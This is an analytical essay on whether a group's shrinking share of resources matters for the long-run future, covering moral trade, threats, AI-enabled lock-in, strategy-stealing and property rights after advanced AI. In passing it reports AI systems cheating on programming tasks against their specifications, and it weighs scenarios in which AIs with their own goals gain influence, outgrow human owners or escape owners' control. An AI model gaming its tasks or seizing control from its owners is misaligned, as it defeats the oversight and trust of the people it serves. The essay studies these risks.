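One argument is that people should try to make the future better by everyone's standards before they compete for shares of it. *Considerations for growing the pie*, a 2026 post, gives reasons for this. People get more help with projects that others also want. They are less likely to do harm if they turn out to be mistaken. And if they care at all about what others want, they also value other people's gains.

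The post also quotes an argument about cooperation that goes back to Christiano's *Against moral advocacy* (2013). In it, 100 groups start with one unit each. Each group can either add two units to a common fund that all of them share equally or take half a unit from the others. A group gains only 0.02 units from its own contribution to the fund but 0.5 from taking, so whatever the others do, it does better by taking. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, because if every group takes, they all end with one unit, and if every group adds, they all end with three.

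Christiano asks what you should do if your opponent is an exact copy of you, made a moment ago. The copy will presumably choose as you do, so you should cooperate. This reasoning weakens as two people become less alike, but Christiano would often cooperate with no realistic hope of anything in return. He thinks the case may be even stronger for groups. He opposes efforts to change society's long-term values because he thinks they would not be particularly desirable even if they worked. Brian Tomasik had argued on the website Reducing Suffering for spreading one's own values, but later added a note accepting much of Christiano's case for compromise. He makes an exception for using argument to help people discover what they really care about, which he thinks others should welcome.

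Real groups differ, and some will take while others add. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* objects that the biggest winners are often those who persuade everyone else to enlarge the total while they prepare to keep it. The commenter says OpenAI did this by attracting talented people to build open AI for all humanity, then becoming closed and profit-seeking. The post partly allows for this, saying that people may put some resources into claiming their share and should at least respond in kind when others try to grab more.

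A complete ban on seeking influence would also have ruled out movements that most people now admire. Forethought notes that abolitionists and campaigners for women's votes spent decades building influence before they could change the law. It recommends ways of gaining influence that work better for people who are right, such as public argument, and suggests giving power to others before taking it for oneself.

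The commenter's remedy is to settle the terms early. Some free-software licences let contributors keep using and changing a program whatever its founder later decides, so people can work on it without trusting the founder. The equivalent for the long-run future would be a binding agreement on how to divide its resources, made while the groups that stand to lose share still have something the others need.

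## Can a small share buy what it wants through trade?

A group with a small share may not need to own the galaxies it cares about if it can bargain with their owners. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a rich collector who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. The collector can acquire most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. If people with unusual moral aims could do the same with galaxies, losing share would set back their aims much less than the longtermist argument implies.

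### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Paul gives 10% of his income to charities for the world's poorest people, and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but in return for a small sacrifice, several hundred dollars a year go to people he wants to help. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ.

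Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, so their donations would roughly cancel out. If both give the money to Oxfam instead, neither side of the gun debate loses ground and Oxfam has $2,000 more.

Ord compares each deal with a default, which is what the parties would do without the deal. Each side will accept only a deal it thinks is better than the default, and how they divide the gain depends on how they negotiate. For a group with 0.01% of the galaxies, the default is whatever it can do with that share.

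The main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul avoids meat and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Inspections and deposits can deal with cheating, but no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. Forethought thinks superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad, which would help with cheating, but an owner might still pretend to have plans for a distant galaxy to charge more for dropping them.

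Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, asked 4,300 Americans before the 2024 presidential election about deals like Rebecca and Christopher's, on party politics and on abortion. Large majorities were open to them. People with stronger views were less willing, as were those told that legislators trade votes. Respondents worried mainly about whether the other side would keep its word and whether people should trade on their beliefs at all. Agreeing to a deal in a survey is easier than carrying it out. The people who care most about distant galaxies probably have strong views, so they may be less willing to trade. Pelc also points out that moral trade is always second best, because each party would rather have everyone share its beliefs.

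### A bargain over the Milky Way

Suppose most people would be almost completely satisfied if the Milky Way became a common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants as much wellbeing as possible everywhere. Forethought suggests that the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could fill all the other accessible galaxies with wellbeing. The minority would give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority hardly wanted the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly imagine this bargaining happening before widespread settlement, so the two groups would be trading claims to places nobody had reached.

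Being easy to satisfy doesn't make people give things away, however. People need to want different things before they can trade. If everyone valued all galaxies equally and preferred having more, even slightly, any swap that gave one side more galaxies would leave the other side worse off.

Forethought expects several such differences to last even in a technologically mature society. Some people will care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, or want rocky planets to live on, or want to preserve especially beautiful regions. Some will want goods soon, for the benefit of people now alive, while others will be happy to wait. *Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, adds that some people care about particular physical things, such as the real Earth, and can't accept a substitute. Others care only about the computation, so someone who wants happy digital minds, for example,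 can use matter anywhere.

The largest gains from trade may come from differences in attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman has satiable values that reach half their maximum at one galaxy. She owns claims to 2 million distant galaxies, but there is an even chance that aliens have already settled all of them. By the satiable formula in the earlier section on value and resources, her claims are worth almost exactly 0.5 to her, the same as one galaxy for certain. Ten safe galaxies would be worth 0.91. Someone with linear values could give her ten safe galaxies for her claims and expect a million galaxies on average in return. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes similar deals, in which risk-tolerant people insure the wealth of more cautious ones before anyone knows how the arrival of advanced AI will turn out.

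Two groups can also gain by using the same galaxy for both their purposes. Someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could together create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls something that serves two sets of values in this way a hybrid good.

### What the small group pays with

The minority in the Milky Way bargain needs to have something the majority wants. Suppose it starts with 0.1% of everything, including 0.1% of the Milky Way. To people with linear values, a thousandth of one galaxy is worth almost nothing compared with the billions of other galaxies, but the majority would still like to have it.

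How much the minority can get depends on how much the majority values distant galaxies. If the majority values all of them together at 0.1% of what it values the Milky Way, the minority can get them all. If it values them at 1%, the same offer gets the minority only a tenth of them. The table shows the most that groups of different sizes could end up with, assuming that every part of the Milky Way is worth the same to the majority and that the group gets the best deal the majority would accept.

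| Value of all distant galaxies to the majority, compared with the Milky Way | Group with 10% | Group with 0.1% | Group with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | All | All | All |
| 0.1% | All | All | 10% |
| 1% | All | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | All | 1% | 0.1% |

A small share can buy a great deal when the majority is almost indifferent to the rest of the universe. But if the majority cares even a little, a group with a tenth of the share can buy only about a tenth as much. If the majority demanded better terms, both groups would end up with less.

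Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, similarly concludes that the terms of a bargain that replaces a fight would depend on each side's chance of winning, and writes that "might makes right". In the paper's example, two equally strong sides compete for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. If each side scores 100 for winning and 0 for losing, each expects 50 from fighting. A compromise that preserves the species ecologists care about most and removes many of the others might give each side about 60.

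If the welfarists had only a 0.1% chance of winning, the ecologists would expect 99.9 from fighting and would accept only a compromise that left them with more than that. Such a compromise could still greatly benefit the welfarists if there were animals whose survival meant almost nothing to the ecologists. Forethought makes the same point about digital minds. Most owners might not care how these minds are treated, but if they had to give up little to treat them well, a minority that does care could offer them enough in return. Trade could therefore prevent some of the misery in galaxies that the minority will never control, as long as the owners give up little by avoiding it.

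The timing of a trade also matters. Tomasik would not want people who aim to reduce wild-animal suffering to settle early for too little, because their movement is small now but could grow. By the same reasoning, a group that expects its share to fall should bargain early. Forethought gives another reason to bargain early. People today might trade distant claims for ordinary comforts, but once they are very rich and have those comforts, their remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

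Tomasik also thinks it would be easiest to divide space before the first probes leave. A later congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would need about 110 million years for each round of talks. Before launch, the parties could give each faction its own region, or agree on a mixture of everyone's projects and send it everywhere, so nobody could cheat by settling more than their share. Either plan relies on settlers keeping the same goals for billions of years, and Tomasik doubts they would. Early bargains also bind people before they have time to reflect, so the sellers might later regret the deal and try to undo it.

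### When the others have linear values too

A majority with linear values has a use for every galaxy, so it will not give up the distant ones for little in return. Forethought expects little gain from trade between people with linear values who don't care when things happen, unless some hybrid good serves both sides. Similar views may even make trade harder. Suppose Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

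The gains from hybrid goods are also limited. If two people with linear values each own half the resources, the best possible hybrid good lets each get almost everything instead of half, so each can at most double their result. A holder of 0.1% could in principle gain much more, but the majority would do better to refuse any hybrid that reduced its own value by more than 0.1%, because the small holder's resources can't add more than that in return.

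The next table shows what a group with linear values and 0.1% of the galaxies can expect if it places no value on galaxies that other people use for their own purposes.

| What the other owners are like | Share of the best possible future the group can expect |
|---|---|
| They refuse to trade | 0.1% |
| All satiable, and almost indifferent to distant galaxies | Up to nearly 100% |
| Mostly satiable, but a tenth of all resources belongs to people with linear values (including the group) | About 1% |
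| All linear, with no hybrid good | 0.1% |
| All linear, with a hybrid good that is half as good for the group and costs the others less than 0.1% | About 50% |

The third row assumes that satiable owners sell nearly all their galaxies to people with linear values, and that the buyers divide them in proportion to what each already holds. The group has 0.1% of all resources but 1% of the resources held by these buyers, so it ends up with 1%.

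Forethought's rough guess about the right moral view implies the same tenfold gain. Forethought guesses that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences, such people will make up about ten in *N* of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind, which implies that about one person in ten will have linear preferences. If one person in a hundred held the right view, they would make up a tenth of those with linear preferences. If only one in a million held it, or about 8,000 people today, they would make up one in 100,000, and trade would raise their result from 0.0001% of the best future to about 0.001%.

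Forethought gives reasons for and against this guess. People who care about things on a cosmic scale are rare today and are unusually likely to be altruists, so they might face few rivals. But great wealth, or reflection with the help of superintelligent AI, could lead many more people to linear preferences. If half of all people ended up with them, trade would only double the small group's result.

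A few people might refuse to compromise at all. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. That person would rather have a 50% chance of all the matter in the universe than half for certain, because a brain made from half the matter would have only a quarter of the value. Other people refuse to put a price on sacred things, and offering them money can make them less willing to deal. They may still accept a concession on something else that is sacred.

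### Things everyone wants a little

People whose main projects have nothing in common may still share some weaker wish. *Moral public goods* (Christiano 2020) describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares about all the peasants put together as much as about themselves. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares only a millionth as much about any one peasant, so giving the dollar away is worth only a hundredth as much to the noble as keeping it. But if a tax took a dollar from every noble for the peasants, the peasants would get a thousand dollars, which each noble would value ten times as much as the dollar they paid. Every noble would therefore refuse to donate but vote for the tax.

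Forethought applies this reasoning to space. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulated copies of themselves or with civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values their own copies a thousand times as much as flourishing civilisations, and doesn't value other people's copies at all. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all created flourishing civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies they value a thousandth as much, and so would be a thousand times better off by their own standards.

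Trade could help small holders with linear values. Suppose a thousand groups each own 0.1% of the galaxies, and no two have compatible projects. If each group also values some shared good a hundredth as much as its own project, each gets 1% of its best possible future if they all fund the shared good, compared with 0.1% if each funds its own project.

But each group would do better still if the other 999 paid for the shared good while it carried on with its own project. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes that temptation, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If only 90% have to sign, people can hope to be among the 10% who don't. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to pay for it. Forethought was at first optimistic about voluntary contracts, but now thinks governments that can tax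 people are the best approach.

The case for spreading power widely depends on people's ability to act together. In Forethought's main models with diminishing returns, the shared good gets the least money when many people hold small amounts and can't coordinate. A single dictator would spend more on it, because one person's private wants are satisfied sooner than everyone's combined. Many owners who can coordinate spend the most, though Forethought found other plausible assumptions under which a dictator would spend more. Coordination makes no difference if people give a fixed fraction of their wealth to good causes regardless of how much those causes can achieve, as people roughly do today.

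Forethought also discusses evidential cooperation in large worlds, which requires no contact between the parties. If the universe contains many beings who reason much as you do, then your choosing the shared good is evidence that they will choose it too, and you can't expect them to contribute if you don't. Even a dictator would then have a reason to fund shared goods. This extends Christiano's argument about cooperating with an exact copy of yourself to beings who are less like you. It persuades only people who accept such evidence as a reason to act.

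People could cooperate on shared goals that aren't worth achieving, such as leaving vast regions of space empty or punishing wrongdoers excessively. They might also prefer narrower causes. Someone who values their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as a universal good would gain more by cooperating with a billion fellow nationals than with ten billion people worldwide.

### Threats

Unlike a trade, which improves on the default, a threat makes the default worse. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

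Even rare threats can do great harm if people carry them out. Suppose 99% of galaxies go to good uses and 1% go to carrying out threats. If a bad galaxy is as bad as a good one is good, the total is 98 out of a possible 100. If a bad galaxy counts a hundred times as heavily, the total is −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone might instead count good and bad separately, each up to an equal limit. On that view, if the 1% is enough to reach the limit on bad, the future is worth at most zero, however good the other 99% is.

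People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried one out. Acting together doesn't remove the danger, because a group that shares a goal may be easier to threaten with something all its members hate. Forethought doubts that the harm from threats would outweigh the gains from cooperation for most people, but those who care mainly about preventing suffering would bear much of the risk while gaining little.

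Ord considers a milder problem, in which someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat starts eating it, hoping others will pay them to stop. He thinks this could reduce the value of moral trade but not make things worse overall, because people would stop making such offers if they thought the offers did harm. Stopping the offers works less well against someone who has already committed to a threat, since refusing to pay doesn't cancel the commitment.

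Nobody has a good estimate of how common threats would be. Researchers publish little on the subject, partly because discussing it can make threats more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into it closely. They doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. If something did prevent threats, they think trade could produce a mostly great future on every kind of moral view they consider except the linear ones.

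### Bans and missing traders

Majority bans could also undo a trade. People might sell distant galaxies cheaply and then vote to ban what the buyers wanted to do there, much as majorities have banned psychedelic drugs. A minority that relies on trade therefore needs protection against such votes as well as something to trade.

If power is concentrated, there may be nobody to make the trade. A handful of rulers may include no one who holds the right moral view, and people outside that group can't buy galaxies with an income that covers only their living costs. So a guaranteed share could give everyone an excellent life and still be useless for moral trade, unless its holders could exchange it for claims on distant resources.

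### How much a larger share still buys

If everyone else is satiable and almost indifferent to distant galaxies, a group with a 0.01% share can get nearly the same future through trade as a group with 10%. Longtermists then lose most of their reason to object to a falling share, as long as people keep their bargains and nobody carries out threats.

The fall still matters a great deal if there are rivals with linear values. Suppose such rivals hold 10% of the galaxies, and satiable owners sell nearly all of theirs to the linear holders in proportion to what each already has. A group that kept its 10% would end up with half of all the galaxies, while one that fell to 0.01% would end up with about 0.1%. Trade would increase the smaller group's share tenfold, but it would still have only about a five-hundredth of what it would have had if it had kept its 10%.

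## Does today's share last, and does it steer the future?

The calculations so far assume that a group with 10% of the world's resources will still have about 10% when people divide the galaxies, and that the group will decide how its share is used. Neither assumption is certain. Many large fortunes have disappeared within a few generations, and people don't always control what they own. If a group's share would fade anyway, or would give the group no say in how resources are used, shrinking that share does not make the long-run future worse.

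### Do early effects wash out?

Many people doubt that anything done today can predictably change the distant future, because they expect its effects to "wash out" over millions of years. They usually make an exception for human extinction, which is permanent. MacAskill argues against this view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it looks, because preventing it mostly affects who lives in this part of the universe. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation while the Earth was still habitable. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle the region at about 50%. That leaves only about one chance in four that it would stay empty. Anyone who wants to prevent extinction must therefore at least believe that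 the replacements would not do much better than humans. People who fear an AI takeover make a similar judgement, since the machines would probably build a civilisation of their own. MacAskill sees no strong reason why someone could make that judgement but not judge whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China.

He argues more broadly that people may soon be able to fix the future in place for the first time. History can be unpredictable for a long time and still settle into a lasting state, as a roulette ball settles into a slot. Until now, rulers and founders, like the owners Christiano described, have died without being able to choose their successors' values or build institutions that would keep to their purposes. Inventions, disasters, rebellions and foreign rivals have also upset their plans. Advanced AI could remove most of these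 obstacles within a few decades.

Forethought takes its definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. On this definition, a locked-in world can keep changing. If one country became dominant, for example, its government might change many times, yet the distant future might still differ predictably from the one its rival would have produced. Lock-in is an extreme form of path dependence, meaning that the final outcome depends on how earlier events happened to go.

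### How influence could become permanent

Suppose a single power controls the world and wants its constitution to last. It could train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, make every military and police robot obey it, and store copies of the AI in many places. The enforcing AIs would change as they learned, so the original would periodically check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they had meant. Two rival countries could protect a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's machines would obey it.

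Rulers could also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even mortal rulers could pass on their values exactly if they could design their successors, and a dictator would have no need to spy on citizens designed never to rebel. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. If moral progress depends partly on older generations dying and newer ones thinking afresh, parents who could choose their children's values might accidentally end that progress. People could also alter their own minds, and a believer might choose to make their faith immune to evidence.

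Other developments would remove sources of disruption. Once people had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention could overturn the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. And if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the first division of them could be permanent. MacAskill estimates that launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output.

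The process could start without any of this technology. A government that secured ten years in power could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible. He expects about a third of the variance in the value of the future to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

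These arguments show how permanence could happen, but it has no precedent. Attackers have eventually overcome every defensive advantage in history, from castles to trenches, and nobody has built an AI that keeps the same goals for even a century. If permanence did happen, the shares that last would be those people held when the world settled down, which could be very different from today's. If star systems are easy to defend, a group could hold 0.01% of them as securely as 10%, but if a single power controlled the world, it might leave other groups with nothing.

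### Can every group copy what works?

Whether shares hold steady until then depends partly on whether groups with equal resources can compete equally well. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines a world where AI systems with their own goals control 1% of resources and humans control 99%, and asks how much of the long-run future humans should expect to shape. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that the answer is 99%. She divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group can do whatever the AI systems can do, then by symmetry no group should expect to end up with more than any other.

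The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI might use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has a matching strategy that would win it about as much flexible influence, meaning influence it can later use for whatever it decides it wants. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes be sure of not losing because they could use any winning strategy their opponent had. If the assumption holds, competition alone won't shrink a group's share. But it compares groups by what they hold once the contest begins, so it doesn't protect people whose main asset was their labour, which has just lost its value.

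Wei Dai commented that this sounds more like a goal than an assumption, since Christiano mostly wants researchers to find and fix the ways it fails. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and that he would welcome a better name for the research goal.

It can fail because some goals are easier to serve than others. Engineers can train an AI to raise a company's profits and check the accounts to see whether it does, but nobody can easily check whether an AI is bringing about what people would want after long reflection. Institutions have the same difficulty, and large groups find it easier to unite behind a simple goal. An owner with complicated values might therefore get less useful help for the same money.

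Humans also have to protect their bodies and minds. During a conflict, people might have to live in sealed shelters to survive engineered diseases, and avoid most outside messages in case they were designed to manipulate. An AI with backup copies would need less of this protection.

Humans want many things besides influence. Suppose the AI devotes all of its 1% to the long run, while people spend nine tenths of their 99% on living well now. The AI then has 1 unit of long-run investment for every 9.9 units of theirs, and ends up with about 9% of the long-run influence instead of 1%. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that leaves the basic picture unchanged. Dai objected that people could still lose much of the value of the universe, if on reflection they would have wanted to care more about the future. Christiano shares part of this worry, fearing that people will hand their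 resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed a good idea at the time.

The last group of failures arises because influence is not zero-sum. Groups can threaten to destroy things, and some may simply want others to have less. One failure helps small groups. Everyone benefits when somebody prevents a catastrophe, so a small group can leave the expense to larger ones and invest its own resources in growth.

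### A game in which it pays to surrender

Dai devised a game to show how a fair-minded player can lose to a reckless one. A and B compete to control the future, and at most one of them can win. They value the outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A would like to win but thinks a future run by B would still be fairly good. B sees no value in a future run by A. A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choice, and pressing the button gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

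A's best move depends on what B would do next. On B's turn, pressing gives B a 60% chance of 3, or 1.8 on average. Passing gives a 50% chance of 3, or 1.5, and surrendering gives 0, so B will press. A can predict that passing would lead B to press, which would give A a 60% chance of 2, or 1.2. Pressing gives A 1.8. If A surrenders, B wins for certain and A gets 2. So A surrenders without B having to do anything.

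A could not do the same to B by swapping places. If A moved second, pressing would bring A 1.8, while passing would bring an even chance of 3 or 2, which averages 2.5. A would pass, and B would know it. B, moving first, would still press the button, because pressing would bring it 1.8 and passing only 1.5. B's strategy works only for someone who doesn't mind much if everything is lost, so A can't copy it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that generous or cautious people will keep their share, because they are in A's position.

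Defenders of the assumption reply that people who care about the long run care mostly about galaxies, whose number is nearly fixed. If researchers had fully solved the problem of making AI do what its owners want, competition for galaxies would be nearly zero-sum. Exceptions would include an experiment that set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy everything in a region expanding at the speed of light.

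Dai doubts this, because a race to settle space could use up much of what the racers are competing for. In a second model, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each burns some of what they own to launch ships, and they divide the new galaxy in proportion to the amounts burned. If the players burn *a* and *b*, the first ends up with (0.5 − *a*) + *a*/(*a* + *b*). When both burn 0.25, neither can gain by burning a different amount. They end up with 0.75 of a galaxy each, whereas an agreement to share would have given them 1 each. A player who refused to race would keep 0.5 and get none of the new galaxy.

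The model assumes that a racer who burns more fuel always gains more. MacAskill estimates that a tiny part of the Sun's output could send probes almost everywhere at close to the speed of light. If so, racers would gain very little from extra fuel. Dai answers that they could use it for more ships, including warships. Forethought calls the likely size of the waste "pretty unclear".

### Three ways shares could move

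Even without threats or races, a group's share depends on how fast its holdings grow compared with everyone else's. The table shows where two groups would end up under different growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Period | Group that starts with 10% | Group that starts with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for everyone | Any | 10% | 0.01% |
| Group 100%, others 150% | 10 years | 1.2% | 0.001% |
| Group 5%, others 4% | 1,000 years | 99.9% | 59% |

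The argument that everyone's wealth will grow at the same rate assumes that AI will let money buy talent directly. Laine (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, suggests that an investment fund might turn money into hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten adds that if everyone has equally good AI advice, everyone earns the same return. The economy might then grow enormously while the distribution of wealth stayed the same.

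Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt this. The one he finds "pretty likely" is that voters will tax immortal, unemployed plutocrats much more heavily than they tax entrepreneurs now. Large families could also split fortunes. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, each grandchild inherits a sixteenth. Alexander doubts this would matter much, because some of the rich would have few children. Ordinary people could save as well. If investments grew a thousandfold in the first year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would start the second with $25 million, far ahead of anyone born later.

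Several of his other reasons concern comfort more than influence. He suggests, for example, that plutocrats who settled the galaxy might fill it with their descendants or with people designed to their specifications. Wealth might then be quite equal, because those settlers would vastly outnumber everyone left on Earth. The people on Earth would still have lost nearly all their influence over the galaxy.

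Equal growth also requires everyone to face the same tax rate, save the same fraction, earn the same return and avoid sudden losses, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Income inequality would then settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has it all. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

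In the past, wages slowed the growth of inherited wealth. When the rich built up more machines, there weren't enough workers to use them all, so each machine earned less and wages rose. Trammell and Patel expect robots that can do all human work to end this effect, so that small differences in saving and returns would build up without limit. The rich already tend to save more. They can also invest in private companies that are closed to small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025.

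The second row of the table shows the effect of such differences when growth is very fast. If one group's holdings grow 150% a year and another's grow 100%, the first multiplies its holdings by 2.5 each year and the second by 2. The faster group therefore gains 25% on the slower one every year, and the ratio between their holdings grows about ninefold in ten years. At those rates, the slower group's share could fall from 10% to 0.01% in a little over thirty years. A head start in space could have a similar effect. One writer on space governance calculates that someone who builds solar collectors from asteroid material, and uses their power to build more, could have eighty times the original collecting area after four years. A rival starting then would need about $40 billion to match an initial investment of $500 million.

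Small holders can gain share if they are the more patient ones. A group that saved a little more, so that its wealth grew at 5% a year while everyone else's grew at 4%, would go from 0.01% of all wealth to more than half in under a thousand years. This is encouraging for longtermists, who have a reason to save that most people lack. Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to whoever starts out richest, saves most, can bind themselves and their heirs to go on saving, and takes about the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule sets that amount by maximising the average logarithm of wealth, which balances fast growth against the chance of ruin. They advise anyone who starts small and wants to catch up to take unusually large risks, and warn that the attempt will probably fail.

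Growth might also reach physical limits before the patient group gained a large share. If energy stands in for wealth, the economy in the third row would use the Sun's entire output after about 790 years, when the patient group would have about 16%. Growth would then depend on how quickly people could reach other stars. Faster growth would leave the patient group with a smaller share at that limit. If everyone else's holdings grew by 100% a year and the patient group's by 101%, the economy would reach the limit in about 45 years, and the group's share would have risen only from 0.01% to about 0.0125%.

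Taxes could override all three patterns. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive tax on capital, agreed between countries, would be essentially the only way to contain inequality, but owners could avoid it by moving their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor with equal holdings in two countries sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

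### Would anyone respect the deeds?

All of this assumes that people will still own what they own now. Some critics think that is absurd. They argue that property rights are entries in government databases that matter only because somebody with power enforces them, and that a superintelligent AI would have more power than any government. Even an AI that respected contracts could talk people into signing everything away. A society of AIs might protect one another's property, as countries recognise one another's borders, without including humans. And a benevolent AI would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

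Alexander agrees that nobody would keep anything if AI turned against humanity, but thinks property could survive if it didn't. Companies now train their AI systems to follow a written specification, and he expects future specifications to contain instructions like those an employer might give a good remote worker, such as to serve customers well and obey the law. A chief executive who wanted to change the specification to seize power would have to get past the company's own safety researchers, its shareholders and the government. If the training works, today's economy would develop into the new one without interruption, because the people in charge have an interest in the present order and nobody would have time to replace it.

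The critics answer that the training doesn't work well enough, since AI systems have cheated on programming tasks even though their specifications forbid it. They also doubt the safeguards, because a whole company might rewrite its AI's instructions in its own interest even if its chief executive couldn't do so alone. They add that new elites have often pushed old ones aside after a change in technology. Alexander replies that a plotter would need help from existing business and government leaders, who would probably want to keep money.

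He defends the survival of property only as one possibility among many. The critics' case weakens the argument for hoarding AI shares more than the argument for caring about influence. If deeds become worthless, the future will depend on what the most powerful AI systems aim at and who chose those aims, so a group's say over their design would matter even more than its wealth. A promise of a small guaranteed share would also be worthless, because it is a property right too.

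### Owning without deciding

Conversely, the law might still list people as owners while machines made all the decisions. *keeping capital is the challenge* warns that investors could completely lose control of their investments even if AI never tried to harm humanity. Owners need reliable information to supervise the people or machines that manage their property, and they may lack it even a few years from now.

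Christiano's 2014 definition is useful here because it depends on whose values resources serve, rather than on who owns them. If a group owns 10% of everything but its AI managers use only a tenth of that for things the group values, the group's share under this definition is 1%. Official statistics would still show its share of wealth as steady.

Christiano and Dai disagree about whether an owner can prevent this. Christiano wants an AI that acts on short-term wishes, such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control". Dai asked which wishes he meant, since an AI that followed only its owner's current wishes would repeat the owner's mistakes and might lose to rivals without that constraint. Christiano answered that he meant the wishes people would have on reflection. Owners may be unable to tell whether they are in control, so the AI has to work out what they would want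 if they understood the situation. Christiano expects a good AI to be right on average.

Having an AI manager may well be the best arrangement available, but the owner's influence then depends on how well somebody trained the AI. An owner who can't tell whether they are in control also can't tell whether the manager is faithful.

Letting AI systems own property wouldn't avoid the problem. Critics of Trammell and Patel point out that AIs instructed to maximise their returns would probably outgrow every human investor and end up with nearly everything. If the law barred AIs from owning anything, they would still run the companies for human owners who understood little of what the companies did.

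### Can people have the guarantee without the influence?

Even with a guaranteed share, people who only want a good life may still need influence, because someone has to enforce the guarantee. Laine expects that once states no longer need people's work, good treatment will depend on the goodwill of whoever is in charge, and advises locking in that goodwill now, while ordinary people still have bargaining power.

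Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that real power can come from being able to disrupt a society as well as from being needed in it, and that people could deliberately maintain such power, just as those who wanted to stay fit started going to the gym when machines took over physical work. But a state with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without any popular support, so it is hard to say what people could do to maintain their power.

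Forethought would put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every space probe, so that enforcement would not depend on humans. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property. Each watchman would be powerful enough to overrule anyone in the new settlement. It would monitor large factories and computers, and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board. It would stop people from seizing others' resources, building weapons that could destroy galaxies or causing suffering on a vast scale, but would otherwise let settlers govern themselves. Settlers could also ask it to enforce their contracts, so someone on Earth could safely make a bargain with someone in the Andromeda galaxy.

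If the plan worked, a person with 25 million stars would need no army or allies to keep them. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the watchmen would enforce only these narrow rules, because a government could use the same surveillance to hunt dissidents. It also worries that a flaw in a single shared design would endanger every settlement at once, while using many designs would make it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each of a hundred designs had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had such a flaw, and one lawless star system might be enough to destroy its neighbours.

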